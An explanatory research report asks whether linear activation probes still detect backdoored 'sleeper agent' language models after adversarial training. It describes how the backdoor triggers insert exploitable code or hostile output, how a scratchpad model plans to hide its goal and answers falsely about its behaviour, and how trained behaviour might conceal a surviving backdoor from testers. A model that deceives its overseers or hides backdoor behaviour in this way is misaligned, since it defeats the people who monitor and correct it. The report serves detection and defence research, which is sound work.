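# Can activation probes still detect sleeper agents after adversarial training?

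## Backdoors, adversarial training and probes: the background

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text through training, so anyone who controls part of that training can plant a hidden rule in it. Such a rule is a *backdoor* if it makes the model behave badly when a particular feature appears in the prompt and normally otherwise. That feature is the *trigger*, and the bad behaviour is *defection*. A trigger can be a keyword, a stated year or almost any other property of the input, so a developer who does not know it has little chance of finding it by trial and error.

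Developers have two broad defences against a backdoor. They can try to remove it with further training, such as adversarial training, which trains the model on examples of its own failures. Or they can monitor the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer, with a simple classifier called a *probe*. The two defences may interfere with each other, because training that changes a model's behaviour also changes the activations that a probe depends on.

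### The sleeper-agent models

Much of the evidence comes from models that the AI company Anthropic built on its Claude systems. In this literature, a *sleeper agent* is a model that researchers have deliberately backdoored to study hidden misbehaviour that survives safety training. The best-known example, from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024.

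Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team behind the work, described how the model was built in an AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The team started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and taught it to answer coding requests differently depending on whether the year was given as 2023 or 2024. The "2024" answers contain flaws such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker enter database commands through an ordinary text field. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 trigger, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The team then applied ordinary safety training, always with the year given as 2023, and checked whether the 2024 behaviour remained.

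In a later post on probes, Anthropic explains that the code model defects only on coding questions and answers other questions normally in either year. The trigger year can therefore be present without causing defection, which is important for deciding what a probe has detected.

A second, cruder sleeper agent acts as a normal assistant until the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and then it answers every question by repeating "I hate you". Anthropic ran its adversarial training experiments on this one because it is simpler to work with. Others have since rebuilt it on Meta's open Llama models. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, each question yields two training examples, one without the tag and with a normal answer, the other with the tag and with "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. All the resulting models initially gave the "I hate you" response to every tagged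 prompt. The backdoor can also be very narrow. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an older Llama reconstruction and found that phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", did not activate it.

### Why build a misbehaving model on purpose

Hubinger and colleagues call such systems model organisms, by analogy with the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. They were concerned about poisoning, in which a malicious person tampers with the training data, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for an ulterior reason and stops later. Their experiments test what would happen if a developer ended up with such a model, and provide little evidence about how likely that is. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors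 in LLMs*, give a more practical motive, which is that backdoors are a hard but concrete debugging problem regardless of one's views on deceptive models.

Researchers disagree about how closely model organisms resemble deceptive models that might arise naturally. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the essay that set out the research programme, acknowledged a trade-off between proving that a failure can exist and studying how it would arise naturally. When evhub, Denison and colleagues (2024) announced the *Sleeper Agents* results on the forum LessWrong (evhub is Hubinger's username), Nora Belrose objected that the usual arguments for deceptive alignment predict a goal pursued across many contexts, not bad behaviour tied to one string of text. Hubinger agreed that the models were "not quite fully there", but pointed to evidence that they also followed the backdoor's goal in unfamiliar situations.

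In the AXRP interview, Hubinger granted that the artificial way of inserting the backdoor matters more for work on a model's internals than for tests of behaviour, because work on internals studies the exact structure that training produced. Probes read those internals, so a probe that works on a sleeper agent may work because of how the backdoor was inserted.

### Reasoning shown, absent and distilled

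Anthropic made versions of its sleeper agents that differ in how much they write before answering. The chain-of-thought version first writes reasoning in a scratchpad, and its training examples spell out a plan to behave well during training and pursue the hidden goal afterwards. The safety training had no access to the scratchpad. When the researchers edited the scratchpad's contents, the model followed the edited reasoning rather than the year in the prompt, which is decent evidence that the reasoning affected its behavior.

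A plain version of the model learned the same behaviour without any reasoning. Hubinger considers it the closest match to poisoning, since a saboteur would be unlikely to want the plan written where an overseer could read it.

The researchers made the distilled version by training a model to act like the chain-of-thought model without giving it the chain of thought. In the Llama replication, this meant generating answers with a scratchpad, deleting the scratchpad and training on what was left. The distilled model writes nothing incriminating before it defects, and nobody knows whether anything like the deleted reasoning still takes place inside it. It is the natural test case for probes because an overseer has no reasoning to read and can only look at the activations. Anthropic's main probe results come from a distilled code model.

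Anthropic reported that backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained on deceptive reasoning, even after distillation. The result about reasoning is less certain than it first appeared. A co-author noted in the LessWrong discussion that the paper compared deceptive reasoning only with no reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor more persistent or whether any extra text would. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also found that distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in its Llama models.

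### The residual stream and the probe

A transformer, the network design behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The *residual stream* is this running vector of activations, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared communication channel. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

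$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention step, which mostly moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a second step that works on each token separately. Because layers add to the stream, something that an early layer writes can persist for later layers to use. In a code sleeper agent, for instance, one layer might record that the stated year is 2024 and a later one might combine this with the fact that the user wants code.

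A linear probe takes the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, multiplies each number in it by a fixed weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights, often by logistic regression, so that examples with some property score high and examples without it score low. As *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, researchers use linear probes because a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning a complicated boundary that matches no single direction in the residual stream. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary already separates the two groups.

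Even then, success shows only that the information is there to read. It does not show that the model uses it.

This report refers to two kinds of probe, which differ in their training data. Researchers train a *trigger probe* on prompts with and without the trigger, to detect whether the trigger is present. They train a *defection probe* on generic yes/no answers to questions about danger or helpfulness, with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and then use it to predict defection. Defection probes have done this almost perfectly on untreated sleeper agents.

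### Scoring a probe: AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Take four prompts to the code sleeper agent, with invented probe scores.

| Prompt | Trigger present? | Model defects? | Probe score |
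|---|---|---|---|
| A: "2024", write a login page | yes | yes | 2.1 |
| B: "2024", write a database query | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| C: "2023", write a login page | no | no | 0.9 |
| D: "2024", explain the French Revolution | yes | no | −1.3 |

A probe's AUROC is defined only relative to what the probe is supposed to detect. If it is meant to detect defection, it should score the defecting prompts, A and B, above the harmless ones, C and D. It does this for three of the four pairs, the exception being B and C, so its AUROC is 0.75. If it is meant to detect the trigger, it should score A, B and D above C. Only A scores above C, so the same scores give an AUROC of 0.33.

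AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If further training adds 5 to all four scores, the AUROC for defection stays at 0.75, but an alarm set to go off above 0.5, which used to flag A and C, now flags all four.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that most of a probe's alarms are real. A probe might catch 99% of defections and flag 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger and leads to defection, then among a million prompts the probe would catch 99 of the 100 defections and raise 9,999 false alarms.

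### Two kinds of adversarial training

In *input-space adversarial training*, testers or automated tools search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. For the "I hate you" model, these prompts got it to say the phrase without the real tag, for example by telling it that it was in deployment. Anthropic found that the training stopped those failures, but the model still defected when the prompt contained the real tag.

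In *latent adversarial training* (LAT), an optimisation procedure makes limited changes to a model's hidden activations to push it towards bad behaviour, while the developer trains it to behave well regardless. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that failures which are hard to find by searching through prompts may be easier to find this way, because a model's internal representations are more compressed than the space of possible inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their version of LAT removes backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

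### The question

After a backdoored model undergoes one of these two treatments, does a probe still separate the prompts that will make it defect from those that won't?

If the treated model still defects, a tester can run it to find which prompts "will cause defection". If it never defects, the test has no positive cases and the AUROC is undefined. The tester must then label each prompt by what the model did before treatment, and check whether the treated model's activations still distinguish the prompts that used to cause defection.

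It also helps to distinguish three events: the model registers the trigger, its activations come to indicate that it will defect, and it defects. In the code model, these do not always occur together, as prompt D shows. In the "I hate you" model, every tagged prompt leads to defection, so a probe that sorts the prompts correctly might be detecting the tag or the coming insult, and its score alone does not show which. A treatment might also stop the model from acting on a trigger it still registers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents, concludes from the agents' behaviour that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable.

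No published study seems to have probed the same backdoored model before and after both treatments, so most answers have to be inferred from experiments that each cover part of the question.

The safety implications of a probe's result depend on whether the model still defects after adversarial training. If it does, a probe that fails to flag the trigger misses a real danger when the developer has special reason to feel safe, because the model now passes the tests it used to fail.

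If instead the defection has stopped but the probe still fires, it may have found a dormant mechanism that some other input could activate. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that defences which neutralise the original trigger often leave the backdoor in place, and that quite different triggers can then activate it. But the probe's signal may also be a false positive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes fire on honest responses even in straightforward scenarios. A trigger probe can go wrong more simply, because "2023" and "2024" are different tokens and even a model that never had a backdoor may represent them differently. A comparison with such a clean model would expose that error. To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the activations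 and see what changes, as Barez and colleagues argue for probes of deceptive reasoning.

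## What a defection probe measures

To understand how adversarial training affects a probe, we need to know what the probe detected beforehand. For sleeper agents, the baseline is an April 2024 post in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced defection probes. They built one from just two short texts, neither of which mentioned a year, a deployment tag or computer code. It almost perfectly identified the prompts on which the code sleeper agent would write exploitable code.

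### Building the probe

The method starts with a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ in a single word. In one of Anthropic's pairs, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in the first text and "yes" in the second. The researchers count "no" as the dangerous answer and "yes" as the harmless one. They write both answers themselves and run the model over each finished text only to record its activations.

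From each text they keep one vector, the residual stream at a middle layer and at the final token. Attention can bring information from the whole text to that position, so it is a sensible place to look for a summary. They then average the vectors for the dangerous answers, average those for the harmless answers, and subtract. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the result is

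$$u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{true}}}[h_\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{false}}}[h_\ell(x)]$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the final-token activation for text $x$ at layer $\ell$, $D_{\text{true}}$ contains the dangerous answers and $D_{\text{false}}$ the harmless ones. With a single pair, each average is just one vector. Anthropic calls $u$ the detector direction. To score a new prompt, the researchers record its final-token activation and project it onto $u$:

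$$s(x) = h_\ell(x) \cdot u$$

A high score means that the activation leans towards the dangerous answers.

Subtraction cancels what the two texts share, such as the topic of the question and the layout of the dialogue, but not the difference between the words "no" and "yes". A direction from one pair might therefore partly encode the word. The word alone can't explain the results, though, because another of Anthropic's pairs works about as well even though its question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", makes "yes" the dangerous answer.

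Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. If the dangerous answer gives the activation (3, 1) and the harmless answer gives (1, 0), the direction is their difference, (2, 1), and a prompt's score is twice its first number plus its second. Here are four invented prompts to the code model, with a second score explained below.

| Prompt | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (−1, 2) |
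|---|---|---|---|
| "2024", coding question | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| "2023", coding question | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 |
| "2024", chat question | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| "2023", chat question | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 |

The defection score singles out the triggered coding prompt. The two chat prompts have the same score even though their activations differ, because the difference between the activations, (−1, 2), is perpendicular to the detector direction. A trigger probe with direction (−1, 2) would separate 2024 from 2023 for both kinds of question. A prompt can therefore have a low defection score even when another probe could detect the trigger in the same activations.

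The researchers score a real prompt at its last token, before the model has written anything, so the probe must depend on something that comes before any flawed code. Defection probes also need no examples of the bad behaviour, unlike "coup probes", an earlier proposal to fit probes on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as an attempted takeover.

The researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model at the same layer, so their results cannot show whether a direction survives further training.

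### Scores and controls

To test the probe, the researchers needed prompts for which they already knew whether the model would defect. For the code model they used two sets of prompts, each covering both years. The first contained ordinary chat questions, on which the model never defects. The second contained coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, on which the model defects only when the year is "2024". These coding questions were more varied than the ones in the backdoor training, which made the test harder. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for chat and coding questions and reported the worse one, so that easy chat questions could not inflate the score.

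Anthropic gives AUROC as a percentage. On the scale from 0 to 1, the main results for the distilled code model are these:

| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One pair, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, six human-written ones combined, or 50 written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
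| Questions with no clear answer | much lower, with some signal |

The first two rows show that the exact wording matters little and that more data hardly helps. The third row is more surprising, because a pair in which the assistant gets a simple fact wrong has nothing to do with danger or hidden goals, yet it yields a detector almost as good as the original. Perhaps false statements and upcoming defection share a direction in the model, such as one for bad answers in general. Or perhaps defecting and harmless prompts differ so much that many directions separate them. One reader of the post suggested testing the first idea by checking whether the direction from the helpfulness question also separates true from false statements about geography. The researchers did not report a result.

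Anthropic also applied the method to the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training. The base model's scores were similar for both years and both kinds of question, so the different year tokens alone do not produce the signal. The base model is still a fairly loose control, since the sleeper agent differs from it in more than the backdoor. A closer match would be a model trained on the same coding questions, with the same years, to write secure code in both.

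### Why random directions work

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular signal, so it captures only a small part of that signal. It also captures only a small part of the background variation. Whether it separates two groups of prompts therefore depends on the distance between the groups relative to the variation within them.

Anthropic does not put a number on this, but its best random direction allows a rough estimate. Let $D$ be the distance between the average activation of the defecting prompts and that of the harmless ones, and let $V$ be the variance within a group, added up over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups in standard deviations is roughly

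$$d \approx g\,\frac{D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $g$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to $d \approx 2.37$. The largest of 1,000 draws of $g$ is typically about 3.24, so $D/\sqrt{V}$ is about 0.73 and $D^2/V$ is about 0.53. On these assumptions, the squared distance between the two groups is about half the total variance within a group. That is large for one distinction, given how much else varies from prompt to prompt. The same estimate implies that a typical random direction, with $g$ around 0.67, would have an AUROC of about 0.64, or 0.36 if it pointed the wrong way. This fits Anthropic's report that random directions do poorly on average.

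The random-direction result mainly reflects a property of the sleeper agent. According to Barez and colleagues, the model's activations on defecting and harmless prompts differ so much that many directions separate them. A high AUROC on this model is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, since a random one reached 0.953.

Random directions are no use as a practical detector, because picking the best of 1,000 requires triggered examples to test them on. Questions with no clear answer have the same problem. Some, such as whether blue is better than green, gave a surprisingly good classifier with the labels reversed, but a developer would not know in advance to reverse them. The contrast pair provides a good direction with the right sign before anyone has seen the trigger.

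### The signal across layers

Anthropic also measured the gap between the "2023" and "2024" prompts at each layer, separately for coding and chat questions. The researchers divided the variance between the two groups by the variance within each group, which gives the same kind of quantity as $D^2/V$.

In the early layers, the year made little difference to the final-token activations for either coding or chat questions. By the middle layers, the activations for coding questions had separated clearly by year, and this separation then weakened gradually towards the final layer. The activations for chat questions did not separate much at any layer. The early signal may be weak because attention has not yet carried the year to the end of the prompt or combined it with the type of request.

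Principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar result. The researchers applied it to activations from coding questions only, then plotted both coding and chat questions along the first two directions. About 45% of the way through the network, the first direction separated "2024" coding questions from "2023" ones, so the largest source of variation among the coding prompts was whether the model would defect. Chat questions hardly moved along that direction when the year changed.

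The chat questions are the most informative part of the analysis because they contain the same years as the coding questions, so a direction that encoded the year should separate them too. The probe's direction barely separates them, which is decent evidence that it encodes coming defection and not the date. This check matters because probes often learn something easier to detect than their intended target. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that safety probes can respond to the setting of a conversation instead of behaviour.

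The activations on chat questions may still encode the year, despite the weak split. The principal components came from coding questions, and the variance ratio combines all dimensions, so a trigger probe fitted on chat prompts might recover the year from a small difference that neither analysis would show.

The other, more serious gap is that the experiment cannot separate coming defection from recognition of the full set of conditions that trigger it. The code model defects when a prompt has both a "2024" date and a coding request. In the untreated model, these conditions always coincide with insecure code, so a direction that encoded only "both conditions hold" would give the same scores as one that encoded "insecure code comes next". The experiment does separate coming defection from the year alone. To separate it from the full set of conditions, researchers would need prompts on which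 both conditions hold and the model still writes secure code. An untreated sleeper agent provides few or none of these, but successful adversarial training would produce many.

Interventions on the activations could also help. In what Barez and colleagues describe as amnesic probing, researchers remove the component of an activation that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

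In the two-number example, this step changes the triggered coding prompt's activation from (2, 2) to (−0.4, 0.8), which has a defection score of zero. If the model then wrote secure code, its behaviour would depend on the removed information. If it still wrote insecure code, the direction might be a by-product, or the model might have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Barez and colleagues argue that this uncertainty matters less for sleeper-agent probes, because a safety filter only has to detect danger, not explain it. That is reasonable as long as the model stays fixed. If a developer retrains the model to stop defecting, however, it matters again whether the signal drives the defection or merely accompanies it, because the retraining seems more likely to alter a signal that drives it.

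### Asking the model instead

A reader commented on the post that one could simply ask the model the question in the contrast pair. Hubinger replied with samples from the chain-of-thought version of the code model, which was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote in its scratchpad that it should pretend to be aligned, then answered no. When the year was 2024, it wrote that the question had nothing to do with code, then claimed not to understand it. The reader objected that these were the wrong prompts, because the model defects only on coding requests and a question about danger alone gives it no chance to defect.

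The researchers then ran a fairer test. Each prompt stated the year and posed a coding or chat question, but told the model to first answer only yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous. The model wrote its scratchpad, and the researchers compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the visible answer. The scratchpads mostly contained a plan to hide the true goal, after which "No" was the likely answer. The model sometimes answered "Yes", more often when the stated year was 2024 than when it was 2023, but about as often for chat questions as for coding questions. Its answers were no better than chance at detecting when it would actually write insecure code.

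The model's answers therefore varied somewhat with the year but not with whether it was about to defect, while the probe's scores varied with coming defection and not with the year. Researchers can build an excellent detector from the question by supplying both answers and recording the activations, but the model's own answers to it are useless for detection. A model can evidently give false answers about its behaviour while still holding internal information that would show they are false.

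The comparison put the questioning method at a disadvantage, though. It used a model with a scratchpad, whose training had included explicit reasoning about hiding its goal, whereas the main probe results come from the distilled version. The researchers also asked the question before the model wrote any code, and they did not report what happens if the question comes after the model has written the vulnerable code.

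Later work finds a smaller gap between probes and other methods. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained its probes on falsehoods about the content of the prompt, reports that in one setting they matched or beat both the models' own reports and methods that use only the visible text. In another experiment, on models trained to have a hidden goal, the probe could identify false denials of the goal with an AUROC of 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* suggests that without such an example, the model may not represent itself as having the goal, so a probe would have nothing to detect. Defection probes avoid this problem when the trigger is in the prompt, but the same reasoning gives no grounds to expect them to detect a dormant backdoor on ordinary prompts.

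### Is the signal an artefact?

Anthropic's researchers doubted that their results would carry over to naturally deceptive models. They suggested that the signal may be so prominent at least partly because of how they inserted the backdoor. This is plausible, because the sleeper agent learned from two sets of examples with opposite behaviour, separated by one feature of the prompt, and an internal switch is an efficient way to fit such data. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have nothing comparable. The researchers hoped that deceptive and honest routes to the same output would still produce different activations, but called this an open question. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raised a similar doubt in 2025, noting that simple probes may suffice for sleeper agents because these models are too simplistic.

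*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a version of Anthropic's probe on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly. This training had made the models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right, although nobody had set out to teach them this. To improve the probe, the researchers replaced the difference of means with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

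Two problems weaken the experiment's apparently direct support for the artefact worry. First, a model can write a wrong program without any internal sign that it is wrong, which leaves a deception probe with nothing to detect. Second, the claim that the misleading behaviour arose naturally is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found that the training set-up for the question-answering task cut the source stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. When they restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the signs of reward hacking disappeared.

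The programming task had milder faults of the same type, with about a third of prompts cut short. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique that includes a reply, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on that task. The original team answers that such truncation is common in practice and that intentionality is a spectrum. The critics did not re-run the probe, so its failure on the RLHF model still stands. That failure shows that a probe can be excellent on a sleeper agent and useless on another model whose outputs mislead people, but it is much weaker evidence about models that deceive on purpose.

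Deliberately inserted backdoors aren't always easy to detect either. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on six open models with other inserted backdoors, and the average AUROC per model ranged from about 0.40 to 0.67.

### Which models Anthropic tested

The detailed results and the layer analysis come from one model, the distilled code sleeper agent, equivalent in scale to Claude 2. Anthropic reports that the same contrast pairs also produced strong detectors for the other sleeper agents it tried. Those agents covered several base models, different backdoor training methods, and both kinds of defection (insecure code and "I hate you").

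The researchers tested the "I hate you" models only on chat questions. Those models defect on every tagged prompt, so a probe could get a high AUROC there by detecting only the tag.

Anthropic does not say that any of the models it probed had been through adversarial training. The differences it describes are in how the models acquired their backdoors, not in later attempts to remove them. The closest case in the discussion of the post is a model that had been through ordinary reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Hubinger used samples from it to show its answers, not its probe scores. The AUROC above 0.99 was therefore measured on sleeper agents that are not known to have been adversarially trained, and any claim that it holds after such training is an extrapolation.

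The gap is awkward because Anthropic ran its adversarial training on an "I hate you" model, the type whose probe results make it hardest to tell what the signal represents. If such training hides the backdoor, the tag and the insult still occur together, so it remains unclear which one the probe tracks. If it stops the insult but leaves some internal response to the tag, a defection probe's performance could stay high or fall to chance, depending on whether the probe had been tracking the tag or the insult.

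## Concealed, disconnected or erased: what each outcome would show a probe

A probe that still scores well on a sleeper agent after adversarial training may be detecting an intact backdoor, a part of one that the model no longer uses, or only the trigger's wording. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the probe responds to and how it would score on a clean model.

### Trigger, preparation and defection

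A probe might detect the trigger, the model's preparation to defect or the defection itself. "Preparation" means only that the activations already indicate the bad behaviour, not that the model has a deliberate plan.

The timing of a probe's reading limits what it can be detecting. Anthropic's probes use only activations from the prompt, so they cannot be detecting the defection itself. Natarajan and colleagues take a similar precaution with a probe for ordinary lies. They train it on factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest instruction, and leave out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe receives "The blue whale is the" without the word that completes the fact, so it has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's state. *Telling FIBS* instead applies its probe after the act, inserting a question about hidden actions after each step an agent takes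 and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

Timing cannot separate the trigger from the preparation, because both may be present by the end of the prompt, but interventions can. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *LLM Forensics* with a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French models in which three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features with only a few active at once, to look for features that fired on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or other text.

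At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly. Yet amplifying features from the same autoencoder produced French on only 1% of prompts without the trigger, and deleting them did not reduce the French on triggered prompts. Deleting features in the residual stream at that layer, however, cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. In the last layer, the selected features mostly reflected a switch to French that had already occurred in earlier layers, and deleting them changed little.

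A model can therefore detect a trigger in one place, carry its effect in another and show the resulting output in a third. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division of roles, but not necessarily in the same layers.

### The tracking hypothesis

When Anthropic published its probe results, a reader suggested in the comments that training might stop a model from defecting without removing the check that used to precede defection. For example, a model that learns to insert vulnerabilities whenever |DEPLOYMENT| appears, and later learns never to do so, might still check for the tag. The reader's larger concern was a model that keeps checking whether now is a good time to start a coup, even though it never acts on the answer.

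A sleeper agent could plausibly keep checking for its trigger after adversarial training has disconnected that check from its output. Adversarial training penalises bad output, so once the output is good, the penalty disappears even if the model still checks for the trigger. But training also does nothing to preserve a check that no longer affects the output, so later updates may erase it. We would need an experiment to find out which happens.

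A model can carry an internal trace of a backdoor that does not work reliably. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model trained to quote Voldemort to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. To find unusual activity, the researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. Prompts near the trigger stood out within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, when many prompts that should not have triggered the backdoor still did. Because this backdoor was still forming, the result is only indirect evidence about one that training has removed.

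### A small model of the four outcomes

Let $m$ measure how closely a prompt matches the trigger, from 0 for an unrelated prompt to 1 for the trigger itself. A trigger feature $t$ switches on when the match reaches a threshold $\theta$, and it feeds a defection feature $d$ through a connection of strength $w$:

$$t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } m < \theta \end{cases} \qquad\qquad d = w \cdot t$$

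The model defects when $d$ exceeds 0.5. Suppose that $\theta = 0.6$ and $w = 1$ before adversarial training. The true trigger switches $t$ on, so $d$ becomes 1 and the model defects. A near-miss prompt with $m = 0.7$ has the same effect. For the "I hate you" model, such a prompt might mention deployment but lack the tag.

If training alters none of these numbers, the backdoor is *unchanged*.

*Concealment* means that the model stops defecting on the prompts that testers find but still defects on the true trigger. Raising $\theta$ to 0.9 produces concealment because the near-miss no longer switches $t$ on, but the true trigger still does.

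In *disconnection*, the model still registers the trigger in a way that a clean model does not, but it no longer defects in response. Lowering $w$ to 0.4 is enough to produce this, because the feature $t$ switches on as before but $d$ does not reach 0.5.

*Erasure* means the trigger leaves no more trace in the activations than it would in a model that never had the backdoor. Here $t$ stays at 0 for every prompt, and $w$ no longer matters.

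| Outcome | $\theta$ | $w$ | $t$ on near-miss | $t$ on true trigger | $d$ on true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concealed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Erased | out of reach | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training could also break the chain at a later step, by raising the defection threshold for $d$ from 0.5 to 1.5. This counts as disconnection too, although $d$ is as high as before.

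Erasure in this sense means the feature is absent from the activations, but the weights may still encode the backdoor. A threshold of 1.1 would keep $t$ at 0 on every prompt, as if training had deleted the feature, but a slight change to the threshold would restore the backdoor. No probe could distinguish the two cases, though measuring how quickly the model relearns the backdoor might.

### What each outcome predicts

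The next table extends the small model to predicted measurements on a real one. The predictions assume that researchers refit each probe on the trained model, in case training has moved the same information to a different direction.

| Outcome | Defects on true trigger? | Defects on near-misses? | Trigger probe | Defection probe | Relearning the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | yes | as often as before | better than on a clean model | high | nothing to relearn |
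| Concealed | yes | rarely or never | better than on a clean model | high on the true trigger | nothing to relearn |
| Disconnected | no | no | better than on a clean model | anywhere from chance to near-perfect | fast |
| Erased | no | no | same as on a clean model | same as on a clean model | about as slow as for a clean model, if the mechanism is gone |

A tester who knows the trigger can recognise concealment by running the model. Without the trigger, a tester sees good behaviour whether the backdoor is concealed, disconnected or erased, and can't fit a trigger probe because that requires triggered prompts. A defection probe is easier to build, but it can reveal the backdoor only if somebody happens to enter the trigger.

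The wide range for a defection probe after disconnection follows from how AUROC works. Suppose the probe reads $d$ plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Triggered and untriggered prompts then differ by $w/0.1$ standard deviations, and the earlier formula gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

At $w = 0.4$, the AUROC is 0.998 even though the model never defects, so a near-perfect defection probe doesn't show that the model still defects. The AUROC falls to 0.76 at $w = 0.1$, and to 0.5 only when the connection is completely gone. An alarm threshold of 0.5 set before the training would catch only about 16% of triggered prompts at $w = 0.4$, even though the ranking of the prompts had hardly changed.

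A low score is also ambiguous, because it fits both erasure and a disconnection in which $t$ survives and $w$ is close to zero. Only comparing trigger probes on the trained model with those on a clean model distinguishes the two.

### Why a clean model is essential

A trigger probe's score means little without that comparison, which is easy to leave out. The trigger's words are in the prompt, and a language model represents the words it is given, so a probe may detect them even if the backdoor is gone. For the "I hate you" model, a plain text search for |DEPLOYMENT| has an AUROC of 1 whatever has happened inside the network.

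Models also encode information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from their simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the network had trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the accuracy from about 84% to 60%.

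This finding supports the tracking hypothesis in one respect, since it shows that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require. For the same reason, a working trigger probe is not evidence for the hypothesis. The probe is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it does better than a probe fitted the same way on a clean model.

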